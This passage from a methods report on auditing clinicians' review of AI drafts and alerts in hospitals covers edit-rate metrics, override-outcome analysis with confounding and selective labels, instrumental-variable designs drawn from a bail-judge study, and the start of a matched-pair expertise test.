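Some hospitals use simpler measures, such as how often clinicians start from the draft, how often they send it unchanged, and how long they have it open. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians started from the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, close to the 20% that Physician's Weekly reports for a Stanford pilot. Clinicians presumably pick the drafts they like, so measuring edit distance on only those drafts makes the AI look better than it is. Unused drafts can still take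 up time. According to TechTarget, the NYU researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone, though they couldn't be certain that clinicians read the drafts they didn't use.

### How to grade the edits

To find out whether the edits improve anything, somebody has to judge them:

1. Save the draft exactly as the AI produced it, and the text the clinician signed.
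2. Align the two versions by section, then by sentence.
3. Separate edits that change only the style from edits that change clinical content.
4. Grade each clinical edit as correcting, neutral or damaging.
5. Have independent adjudicators grade a random sample of the same edits, and compare their grades with the original ones.

Attempts to save the AI drafts can fail. Taylor and colleagues studied a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply the editing figure for only 960 of them. Before it starts, a hospital should check that it can retrieve both the AI draft and the final note.

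Alignment matters because clinicians move text around. If a clinician moves a past operation from the history to its own heading, a program that compares section by section will count a deletion and an insertion, even though the facts in the note haven't changed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to mark every changed word, then widened each change to the smallest run of whole sentences that contained it, so that a grader would have enough context to see what the edit does. It also allowed one sentence to match several, since clinicians split and merge sentences.

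Edits to style and edits to content are easy to confuse. Replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" changes only the style. Replacing "due to" with "likely due to" also looks like a change of style, but it expresses less certainty about a cause. The safest rule is to treat an edit as clinical if it changes a number, drug, diagnosis, side of the body, negation or degree of certainty.

Adjudicators should check the AI draft and the signed version against the recording or chart, without knowing which is which, and say which one is right or whether both are acceptable. The edit was a correction if they choose the signed version and damaging if they choose the draft.

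Even perfect grading of edits leaves out the errors that clinicians didn't touch. Suppose clinicians correct 60 errors in a month. If 60 errors remain in the signed texts, they fixed half of the AI's errors, but if 540 remain, they fixed a tenth. So adjudicators also have to read unchanged passages. A draft with three errors is still wrong after a clinician fixes two, so the hospital must judge each output as a whole before putting a catch rate into the net-value formula.

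### Visit notes at Irvine

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses paired drafts and final texts from the University of California, Irvine. An AI scribe drafted 71,173 note sections, such as the history or the plan, and 241 clinicians finalised them. The sections came from 34,726 encounters.

The team compiled a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of everyday and clinical terms and, rather than calculating edit distance, counted how often each kind of term appeared before and after editing. Everyday terms fell by 28.1% and clinical terms by 29.1%, so clinicians were mostly shortening the notes. Only 5.8% of note-sections contained a direct swap of an everyday term for its clinical equivalent, and the most frequent swaps were bland, such as "treatment" for "therapy".

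These counts don't show whether the notes got better. A clinician who deletes a clinical term may be removing a repetition or an important symptom, and the count is the same either way. A change from 5 mg to 50 mg would almost certainly not affect the counts. The study had no reference standard for the drafts or the signed notes, so it can't provide a catch rate or a damage rate.

Guo and colleagues classified edits in far fewer notes from the same health system, but they had people read the notes. Eight coders sorted 1,804 word-level changes, grouped into 713 passages, from 200 notes. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Swaps between everyday and clinical language came up in only 7.2%.

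The codes record what each edit was about, not whether it was needed, so they don't show that clinicians spend most of their edits fixing clinical facts. For example, deleting "EEG not done" counts as an edit to a test, even if the phrase was true but useless. The codebook had no category for shortening or moving text, although clinicians often did both. The coders were doctoral students who worked without the recordings and did not check whether the draft or the edit was right. Their agreement on what edits were about was moderate (κ = 0.57), and judging whether an edit improves a note is harder.

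The sample also consisted of notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they left a draft alone.

The same group then asked clinicians why they edit. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 Irvine clinicians discussed their own habits and some example edits. Of the four reasons they gave, protecting the accuracy of the record was the least common, mentioned by 17. Twenty-six wanted a professional note that was quick to read, 25 wanted precision suited to their specialty, and 25 wanted to meet billing, legal or evidence standards.

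Some of the errors clinicians described were serious, such as a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. But clinicians also edit for other reasons. One writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" partly for legal protection, and another adds details about consent because billing requires them. Such edits may be sensible but make no difference to the patient. Physicians can also be wrong about which edits matter, as in the g-AMIE simulation, where their edits did not raise quality.

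### Patient messages at Dartmouth

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians. About 144,000 of those were training data for the AI models, and the tests used three sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

The team estimated how much editing it would take to turn each AI draft into the reply a clinician had written without it. No clinician edited a draft in this study. An AI judge searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover text in the draft counted as text to delete. The final score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of the draft that the clinician could keep with the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and is low if either share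 is low.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt describing what clinicians usually cover, scored 0.26, which the paper interprets as a 26% reduction in editing. That seems low, but it is close to the 0.24 the team found when they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another on 40 of the messages.

An expert colleague's reply would therefore need about as much rewriting as the AI's, so the score can't distinguish a bad draft from a good one that this clinician would have written differently. Using the score also means assuming that clinicians keep editing until the draft matches what they would have written from scratch. They will probably stop much earlier, sometimes because the draft is good enough and sometimes because of automation bias.

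According to the paper, the team could not use its models for live messages, although Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes the portal as using AI to draft replies.

The breakdown by content is more useful than the overall score. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. These models explained results or possible diagnoses in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In one example from the release, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Somebody grading edits should look for added questions like this, because they are short but can change the course of care.

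### Less editing can leave more errors

If edit distance measured quality well, the texts clinicians changed least would contain the fewest errors. Small and colleagues tested something close to this at NYU Langone Health, using summaries of 100 hospital stays. Each stay had one summary by an AI and one by the patient's physicians. Ten residents edited both versions without knowing which one the AI had written. They had 10 minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary.

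The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the physicians' summaries, measured by normalised edit distance. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and found that the AI-based ones were more complete but contained more made-up or mistaken statements. The physician-based summary had fewer such statements in 26% of comparisons, and the AI-based one had fewer in 9.5%.

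So the summaries that were edited less had more false statements, though most of the differences were slight. The paper takes the lighter editing as a sign that the AI's drafts were better. That may be true of their completeness and structure, but it is hard to accept for their accuracy. The senior physicians didn't rate the unedited drafts, so nobody knows how many errors the residents removed. The AI combined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models would probably invent fewer facts.

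The Davis pilot may show the opposite pattern, heavy editing of good drafts. Its ear, nose and throat specialists rated 26 of their AI drafts and gave every one the top score, meaning no quality concerns. Yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. The pilot included only three of these specialists, and the rated notes were not necessarily the ones with editing data. But if the drafts were that good, most of the edits must have been to style or detail.

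Counting errors before and after editing avoids the problem. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a finding that human review of speech recognition output reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is a large benefit, but reviewers have fewer errors to fix in drafts from current AI scribes.

### Was the draft perfect or unread?

When a clinician leaves a draft unchanged, the edit distance is zero whether they read it carefully and found nothing wrong or never read it.

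At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes unedited. In a separate sample, they judged that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. Taylor and colleagues did not link the two measures note by note, so the published figures can't show how many notes went into the record unedited with a serious error. The number would be zero if physicians read everything and fixed every serious error. If editing were unrelated to errors, it would be about 8 in every 1,000 notes, or about 60 of the pilot's 7,545.

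At Irvine, Cho and colleagues found that four of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to analyse never changed the number of everyday or clinical terms in their drafts. These four may have made other small changes, or their drafts may have needed little editing. Data on how long they spent reading would help show whether they reviewed the drafts carefully.

A reading-time log, which records when the draft appeared on the clinician's screen and when the clinician signed it, can help show whether the clinician had time to read it. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that reading 44,589 AI-written words would take 3.1 hours, or about 240 words a minute. At that speed, the study's median draft of 168 words takes 42 seconds to read, and a clinician who signs it after eight seconds has had time to read about 32 words.

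Long times are much harder to interpret, since the clinician may have been on the phone with the draft open. Review times can therefore rule out a full reading of the draft but can't confirm one. Short times also need careful interpretation, because a doctor who has just seen the patient may sensibly skip the social history and go straight to the medication and the plan. It helps to log other actions too, such as scrolling to the end or opening the medication list before approving a dose.

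Seeding drafts with errors tests whether clinicians catch mistakes in the drafts they appear to have read, which the log does not record. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 50 of 1,000 drafts. Clinicians sign 400 drafts too quickly to have read them and keep the other 600 open long enough to read. In a test with seeded errors, they catch none in the drafts they sign quickly and 60% in the rest. If the AI's own errors are spread evenly across the drafts and clinicians catch them at the same rates as the seeded ones, they will fix 18 and miss 32, including 20 in drafts that nobody read.

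With more time for review, clinicians might catch some of those 20 errors. The other 12 got past clinicians who had enough time, so they need a different remedy, such as a better AI or a second check of doses. If clinicians catch most planted errors even when they sign quickly, the hospital's assumed reading speed is wrong.

An edit doesn't prove careful reading either, because the clinician may have read closely only the part they changed. In the test with 18 patient messages described earlier, for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians made edits but left the error in.

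### When the edit rate becomes a target

Edit rates are easy to measure and look objective, so managers will be tempted to put them into contracts and staff reviews. Tim Burdick, who co-wrote the Dartmouth study, guesses in the university's release that a draft would be of substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. That threshold is reasonable as a guess about workload but would be a bad term to put in a contract.

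A vendor that earns more when clinicians edit less can improve the AI, but it can more easily make the drafts vaguer or imitate each clinician's style. "Continue your medication as prescribed" gives a clinician less to correct than a sentence that states a dose, even when the dose needs to change. Imitating their style saves clinicians work, and many would welcome it, but it would lower the edit rate without making the drafts more accurate. Clinicians might also trust a wrong sentence more readily if it sounds like their own.

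Staff targets can reward poor review, whether they favor less editing or more. A hospital that praises clinicians for low edit rates rewards those who approve everything. If it instead requires a minimum amount of editing as proof of review, clinicians can meet the requirement by rewording things. In the worked example, the clinician who changed only the closing line would meet a 10% minimum, even though the patient would take a tenth of the right dose, and the clinician who corrected the dose would not. Clinicians can meet a minimum reading time just as easily by leaving the draft open while they do something else.

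### What edit rates are good for

Edit rates are still useful as a warning that something has changed. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes to spot changes in how carefully physicians review. Suppose the share of words that clinicians change drops from 9% to 3% in the months after a software update. Either the drafts have improved or the clinicians have stopped checking, and the hospital should audit some drafts to find out which. A sudden rise might mean the update broke something.

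Clinicians' editing is best compared with their own past editing. At Davis, physicians' average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so the hospital-wide figure could drop just because one heavy editor went on leave.

Edits can also help a hospital choose which outputs to audit. Drafts that clinicians signed unchanged within a few seconds are obvious candidates, as are those with a small edit to a number or drug name. Heavily rewritten drafts are worth sampling too, because a clinician who rewrites a whole plan may delete something important.

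A hospital that audits suspicious cases more heavily will overstate its error rate unless it corrects for how it picked them. Suppose clinicians signed 150 of 1,000 notes unchanged and edited the other 850, and the hospital audits 50 from each group. It finds errors in 4 of the unchanged notes and 2 of the edited ones, or 6% of the notes it audited. But each audited unchanged note represents 3 notes and each audited edited note represents 17, so the best estimate is 12 + 34 = 46 wrong notes in 1,000, or 4.6%.

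## Linking overridden AI advice to what happened to patients

A clinician either follows or overrides an alert or treatment recommendation, and there is no draft text to compare with a signed version. When the clinician follows the advice, the result is the same as it would be with AI alone, so the whole effect of review comes from overrides. That effect equals the harm patients would have suffered if clinicians had followed the advice they overrode, minus the harm those patients did suffer. A hospital can count the harm that occurred, but the main difficulty is estimating the harm that would have occurred.

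### From the alert log to the outcome

1. Log every recommendation, what the clinician did about it, and why.
2. Choose an outcome that the advice should change.
3. Fix the time window for that outcome before looking at any results.
4. Compare overridden with accepted advice among patients who were at similar risk when the AI gave it.
5. Have independent clinicians review a sample of charts and judge whether each override was justified.

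*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists what each log entry should include: the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject), the clinician's identity and action, the payment arrangement and the later outcome. The paper comes from a company, Altitude, and sets out a framework without patient results. An evaluator should also log the time of the advice and the software version.

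A clinician's first click doesn't always show whether they followed an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, because many physicians seemed to accept an alert but then prescribed the same thing again.

Unanswered alerts should be counted separately from rejected ones. Ignoring an alert may affect the patient in the same way as rejecting it, but only a rejection is evidence of a clinician's judgement. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians responded to 53% of its alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. A hospital that counted alerts as overridden if they went unanswered for an hour would misclassify the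 36% that clinicians answered later.

Reasons matter because overrides can have very different causes. Singh and colleagues distinguish five, using a recommendation to start a heart failure drug:

- Context: the clinician knows something that isn't in the chart, such as that the patient has stopped taking the tablets.
- Judgement: the clinician has the same facts as the AI and disagrees, for instance because the patient's potassium is too high.
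- Workflow: the clinician agrees but has no time to counsel the patient until next week.
- Protocol: the clinic requires a cardiologist's approval.
- Capability: the clinician has never started this drug and refers the patient elsewhere to avoid the risk.

Few clinicians will tick a box for the last reason, so the evaluator would have to infer it from patterns. Often clinicians document no reason. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of alerts, and 37.7% had no documented reason.

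### Choosing the outcome and the window

The patient outcome measured should be specific to the advice that was overridden. In *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018) studied alerts about high drug doses in intensive care. After an alert about digoxin, a heart drug, they looked for a slow heartbeat with symptoms. Death would have been a poor outcome to use, because 182 of the 755 patients died but the team linked none of those deaths to the drug-related injuries it found.

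A change in what clinicians do doesn't show that patients benefit. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury. The alerts changed treatment in both trials but didn't improve patients' outcomes in either. In the first trial, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with alerts and 8.6% without.

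How long to follow patients after an override depends on the disease. Wong and colleagues looked for injuries between the override and the end of the drug order. Cancer screening requires much longer follow-up. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined mammograms that an AI had scored as high-risk and two radiologists had read as negative. It counted a woman as free of cancer only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up.

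The evaluator also needs to know what the clinician had already done when the alert arrived. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If a doctor has already ordered the culture, accepting the alert does little more than repeat the doctor's own earlier judgment, so such alerts belong in a separate group.

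### Why overriding can look safer than it is

Clinicians don't override at random. They are more likely to dismiss alerts about patients who look well, and those patients usually do well anyway. This is confounding: a third factor, here the patient's risk, affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose a hospital logs 1,000 alerts:

| Alerts | Response | Patients | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
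| Low-risk | Overridden | 700 | 28 | 4.0% |
| Low-risk | Accepted | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| High-risk | Overridden | 50 | 10 | 20.0% |
| High-risk | Accepted | 150 | 21 | 14.0% |
| All | Overridden | 750 | 38 | 5.1% |
| All | Accepted | 250 | 23 | 9.2% |

Within each risk group, patients suffered more harm when their clinicians overrode the alert than when the clinicians accepted it. Overriding looks much safer overall because 93% of the overrides concerned low-risk patients, compared with 40% of the acceptances.

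To estimate the effect of clinician review, the evaluator takes the harm rates among patients whose clinicians accepted the AI's advice and applies them to the overridden patients. The 700 low-risk patients would have had 14 harms at a rate of 2%, and the 50 high-risk patients would have had 7 at a rate of 14%. The expected total is 21 harms, but 38 occurred, so the overrides appear to have caused 17 additional harms.

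The estimate is imprecise even if the risk groups are perfect, because the low-risk part of it depends on only two harms among patients for whom the AI advice was accepted. A rough 95% interval for the estimated 17 extra harms runs from 6 fewer harms to 40 more.

The risk groups probably aren't perfect, either. Suppose 20 of the 50 high-risk patients whose clinicians overrode the alert were close to death from another illness, and 7 of the 10 harms happened to them, while none of the 150 patients whose clinicians accepted the alert were that ill. The other 30 had 3 harms, a rate of 10%, below the 14% rate when clinicians accepted the alert. Overriding now looks better for the patients the evaluator can fairly compare. If nobody recorded who was dying, no statistical adjustment can reveal this.

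The AI's risk score is a good variable to adjust for because every patient has one when the AI gives its advice. The evaluator should also adjust for other facts known at that time, such as age, diagnosis and treatment limits, but not for anything that happened afterwards. A later transfer to intensive care may be a result of the override, so adjusting for it could hide harm the override caused.

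### When nobody sees the outcome

Confounding is a problem even when every patient's outcome is recorded. With selective labels, some outcomes are missing because the clinician's decision determines whether they are observed.

Suppose the thyroid tool flags 100 lumps for biopsy, and endocrinologists follow the advice for 60 and override it for 40. The 60 biopsies find 12 cancers. The hospital wants to know how many cancers are among the other 40 lumps, but without biopsies the number could be anything from 0 to 40. Applying the 20% rate from the biopsied lumps would give 8 missed cancers, but the endocrinologists presumably skipped the lumps that looked harmless, so the real number is probably lower.

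A further analysis of the Swedish breast screening study described earlier has this problem. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists in the consensus discussion were less inclined to call a woman back when the AI had flagged her mammogram than when another radiologist had. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports that cancer was more common among women called back after an AI flag than among those called back after a radiologist's flag.

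This result covers only women who were called back. It may well mean that the radiologists demanded more convincing evidence from the AI and so missed some cancers, but it would also appear if the AI's flags were more accurate. Somebody has to follow the women the radiologists sent home to know whether those refusals were mistakes.

### When successful treatment makes an alert look false

The opposite error is to count a useful alert as false because treatment prevented the deterioration it predicted. Suppose a system issues alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom will deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent 24 of the 30 deteriorations. An evaluator who counts an alert as correct only if the patient deteriorated will find 6 correct alerts and 94 false ones, and may conclude that clinicians should have overridden nearly all of them.

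Logan Ellis and colleagues demonstrated the effect at King's College Hospital in London. They tested how well a patient's haemoglobin level and age each predicted death within 24 hours. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, even though a low level can be a sign of serious bleeding. Age did far better, probably because doctors can treat bleeding but not age. A hospital that ranked its alerts by how well they predicted death would send doctors to its oldest patients instead of the ones they could save.

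The same illusion can make a wrong override look justified. For example, a doctor may dismiss a correct alert, but the patient recovers because a nurse or pharmacist steps in. Chart reviewers can correct for this by judging whether the patient was in danger when the alert appeared, ideally before they learn the outcome.

### What older studies of medication alerts found

Hospitals have for decades logged when clinicians override prescribing software's warnings about allergies, interactions and doses. These warnings mostly follow fixed rules, but the same method can be used for newer systems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Across them, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Only five studies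 examined adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine), and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of these events.

The reviewers in these studies agreed unusually well, with κ between 0.79 and 0.97. They used written criteria for each type of alert, which probably explains much of why they agreed more than the reviewers of AI errors described earlier. But criteria that produce consistent judgments can still be too generous. One common reason counted as acceptable was "will monitor", and an override for that reason is safe only if somebody then monitors the patient.

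Wong and colleagues' study shows the strengths of the method and how little it can prove. Over about seven months, clinicians overrode 93.0% of 1,525 high-dose alerts. A pharmacist and a research assistant judged 88.8% of the 1,418 overrides appropriate. Two other reviewers, who didn't know those judgements, then checked the charts for drug injuries. They found 1.3 injuries per 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 per 100 inappropriate ones (p < 0.001).

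That fourfold difference rests on a single patient. There were 11 injuries in all, 10 after appropriate overrides and one after an inappropriate one. The published rates match these counts only if the denominator is the overrides after which the patient received the drug:

| Overrides | Total | Patient received the drug | Injuries | Per 100 who received it | Per 100 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
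| Appropriate | 1,259 | 791 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Inappropriate | 159 | 20 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The difference disappears when calculated per override. Even among patients who received the drug, Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.24, so it is hard to see why the paper reports a significant difference. Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate orders reached a patient, and the paper suggests that pharmacists, nurses or later prescribers stopped many of the others. If so, patient outcomes depend on the hospital's other safety checks as well as the doctor's decision.

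Larger samples don't necessarily contain many more injuries. An earlier study by the same group, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven injuries, which were more likely after mistaken overrides.

These studies also compare good overrides with bad ones, rather than overriding with accepting. The 88.8% figure is more useful for judging the effect of review. If the judgements are right, obeying every high-dose alert would have interfered with 1,259 reasonable prescriptions to stop 159 doubtful ones. All 262 overrides for insulin infusions were appropriate. Clinicians clearly improved on this software, but mainly because at least four in five of its alerts were wrong.

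The evaluator's choice of charts also affects what a review can show. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care and judged 68.2% appropriate. The overrides came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, eight from each, so the 68.2% isn't an estimate for all clinicians. An evaluator should also sample some accepted alerts, because a review of overrides can't find cases where clinicians accepted bad advice.

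### Few studies of newer AI follow overrides to outcomes

Very little comparable work exists on machine learning, and apparently none from 2025 or 2026 links clinicians' overrides of language-model advice to what later happened to the patients. In the Kenyan safety study described earlier, physicians judged from the records whether advice could have caused harm. Singh and colleagues say their validation is under way.

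Even for sepsis, where machine-learning alerts are well established, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured real clinical outcomes. Those three looked at what happened when hospitals introduced or used an alert, which doesn't show whether clinicians were right to dismiss it.

The older TREWS research, included in the August 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, comes closest to linking overridden AI advice to patient outcomes. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, and it linked clinicians' confirmation of the alert to lower mortality. This is evidence that slow or missing responses can be dangerous, but clinicians may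 also confirm faster when the case is obvious or the ward is quiet.

The analysis can't show whether clinicians' dismissals do more good than harm, because it included only patients with sepsis. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Many of the other 62% were presumably false alarms that they rightly dismissed, and the analysis leaves out those correct dismissals.

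The most relevant recent study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), uses clinicians' past treatment decisions to estimate how their patients would have fared if treatment had followed a model's recommendations. On average, the recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the clinicians' decisions, but their quality appeared lower in complex cases, where clinicians might most want help. An override rate that is too high for routine patients may therefore not be too high for complex ones. However, the clinicians had not seen the model's advice, so these were disagreements rather than overrides, and the estimated outcomes depend on the same risk adjustments as the worked table.

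Breast screening offers another indirect comparison. *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk* (Hall, 2025) reports on a retrospective study of more than 82,000 women. When a radiologist and an AI both judged a mammogram positive, the woman was over three times as likely to develop breast cancer later as when only the radiologist did. The AI's disagreement with the radiologist therefore helped predict later cancer risk.

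### Letting chance choose the clinician

A stronger design compares the patients of clinicians who often override the AI with the patients of those who rarely do. If the rota decides which doctor a patient sees, the two groups should be alike, even in ways that nobody recorded.

Suppose one group of emergency doctors overrides 20% of an AI's recommendations and another overrides 60%. Their patients arrive by chance, and 5% of the first group's patients come to harm, against 6% of the second's. Forty extra overrides per 100 patients go with one extra harm, so each extra override adds about 2.5 percentage points to a patient's risk. Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. It needs three assumptions:

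- Patients really do reach doctors by chance, at least within a shift.
- The two groups' patients would do equally well if the doctors overrode the same advice. A doctor who overrides more but also treats patients better breaks this assumption.
- Every recommendation that the frequent overriders accept, the others would accept too. This is called monotonicity, and it fails if the groups differ in which advice they distrust.

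The direction of the override also matters. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people whose risk scores were close to the cutoffs between supervision levels, where chance determined which parole officer handled each person. Reoffending fell when officers overrode the score in favour of closer supervision. But closer supervision might reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so the fall doesn't prove that officers knew whom to pick. Similarly, a doctor who admits patients whom the AI would send home may get better results simply by using more beds.

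### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) dealt with this problem, and with selective labels, in a study of bail judges. The judges used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. The outcome was misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again after release. The labels are selective because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released.

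The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city on the US East Coast. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The analysis has three steps:

1. Take all defendants below some risk score. For each judge, plot the share released against the misconduct rate among those released. Extend the fitted line to 100% released, which estimates the misconduct rate if everybody below that score went free.
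2. Repeat this for many scores, to estimate how the algorithm would perform at any release rate.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that neither looks better just for detaining more people.

The first step works because chance assignment gives judges on the same shift similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Those judges' cases provide most of the missing outcomes. The method doesn't need monotonicity, which would in effect require all the judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct.

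On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. How well a judge did in earlier cases also predicted how well they did in later ones, so the differences weren't just luck. The better judges didn't override more or less often than the others, so override rates may not show a hospital which of its doctors make better decisions. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm considered. Weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and they also detained more low-risk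 people after one of their other defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime. Doctors may react similarly after a frightening missed diagnosis.

The results depend heavily on extending those lines. Without using random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious analysis that used random assignment but extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge still gave a share of at least 87%.

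The findings may not carry over to other algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) randomised whether a Wisconsin judge saw a different risk score, and found that decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than the judge's. Evidence on medical guidelines is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification. They cite another in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

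### What the judges' method would require in a hospital

An emergency department could apply the method to an AI that recommends sending patients home or admitting them. The outcome might be the share of discharged patients who return with serious illness within seven days. Suppose the AI would send home the 80% of patients it rates safest. Within that group, doctors who send home 80% have a 2.0% return rate, and doctors who send home 90% have a 2.5% return rate. Extending the line to 100% gives 3.0% for the AI alone. A doctor who sends home 80% of all patients and has a 3.6% return rate is doing worse than the AI would at the same discharge rate.

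This is right only if patients reach doctors by chance. Angelova and colleagues checked that judges on the same shift had similar defendants, and a hospital can likewise check that doctors on the same shift have patients with similar ages, diagnoses and AI scores. The assumption fails if the triage nurse gives the sickest patients to the most senior doctor, and it rarely holds in a family practice, where patients choose their doctor.

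Doctors must also be aiming at the outcome the evaluator measures. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, but doctors have several legitimate aims. A doctor who admits a frail patient because nobody is at home to help may have predicted the medical risk accurately.

The method also assumes that decision-makers affect the outcome only through the decision being studied, which is harder to meet in medicine than in court. A judge's influence mostly ends with the bail decision, but a doctor also treats the patient before sending them home. If good doctors' patients return less often because they were treated better, the method will wrongly attribute the difference to the doctors' decisions about whom to send home. It therefore suits tasks in which the clinician does little except accept or reject the advice, such as reading scans from a shared radiology queue.

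Finally, the hospital needs many clinicians, including some who almost always follow the AI. Otherwise, the fitted lines must be extrapolated far beyond the data. The bail study had about 610 cases per judge, but its estimates were still generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably. Most hospitals would have to pool their logs with other hospitals or randomise which recommendations clinicians review. A matched-pair test needs less data, but it can only show whether clinicians' decisions contain information that the AI lacks.

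## Testing whether clinicians' decisions carry information the AI lacks

A clinician can make more mistakes than an algorithm and still notice things missing from the algorithm's data. Comparing their accuracy can't reveal this, because the clinician's errors can outweigh the extra knowledge. A matched-pair test instead checks whether clinicians can tell apart patients the algorithm can't distinguish.

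### Two experts with the same accuracy

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate the problem with an invented forecasting task. The outcome Y depends on two facts, X and U, and some luck:

Y = X + U + noise

The algorithm has X but not U. In medicine, X might be the laboratory results and U how ill the patient looks. The algorithm's forecast is simply X, the best possible forecast from X alone. The expert observes both facts but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is above or below zero, and is also inconsistent:

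expert's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise

Here sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. In the paper's simulation, X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, U between −1 and 1, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling the expert's forecasts to best fit the outcomes lowers the expert's error only to 1.92.

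A second expert who ignores U and forecasts sign(X) plus noise is just as accurate, with an error of 2.67, but only the first expert's forecasts can improve the algorithm's. Subtracting sign(X) from the first expert's forecast leaves a noisy signal of U. Adding a quarter of that signal to the algorithm's forecast lowers its error from 1.33 to about 1.21. Doing the same with the second expert's forecast would only add noise.

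The first expert therefore adds information but not accuracy. An expert adds information if somebody could use the expert's forecasts to improve the algorithm's forecasts. The expert adds accuracy if relying on their final decision gives better results than relying on the algorithm. In sign-off, the clinician's decision takes effect unchanged, so extra information helps only if it improves that decision.

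### How the matched-pair test works

Alur and colleagues call their test ExpertTest. It has five steps:

1. Find pairs of patients with the same values for all of the algorithm's inputs, or values as close as possible.
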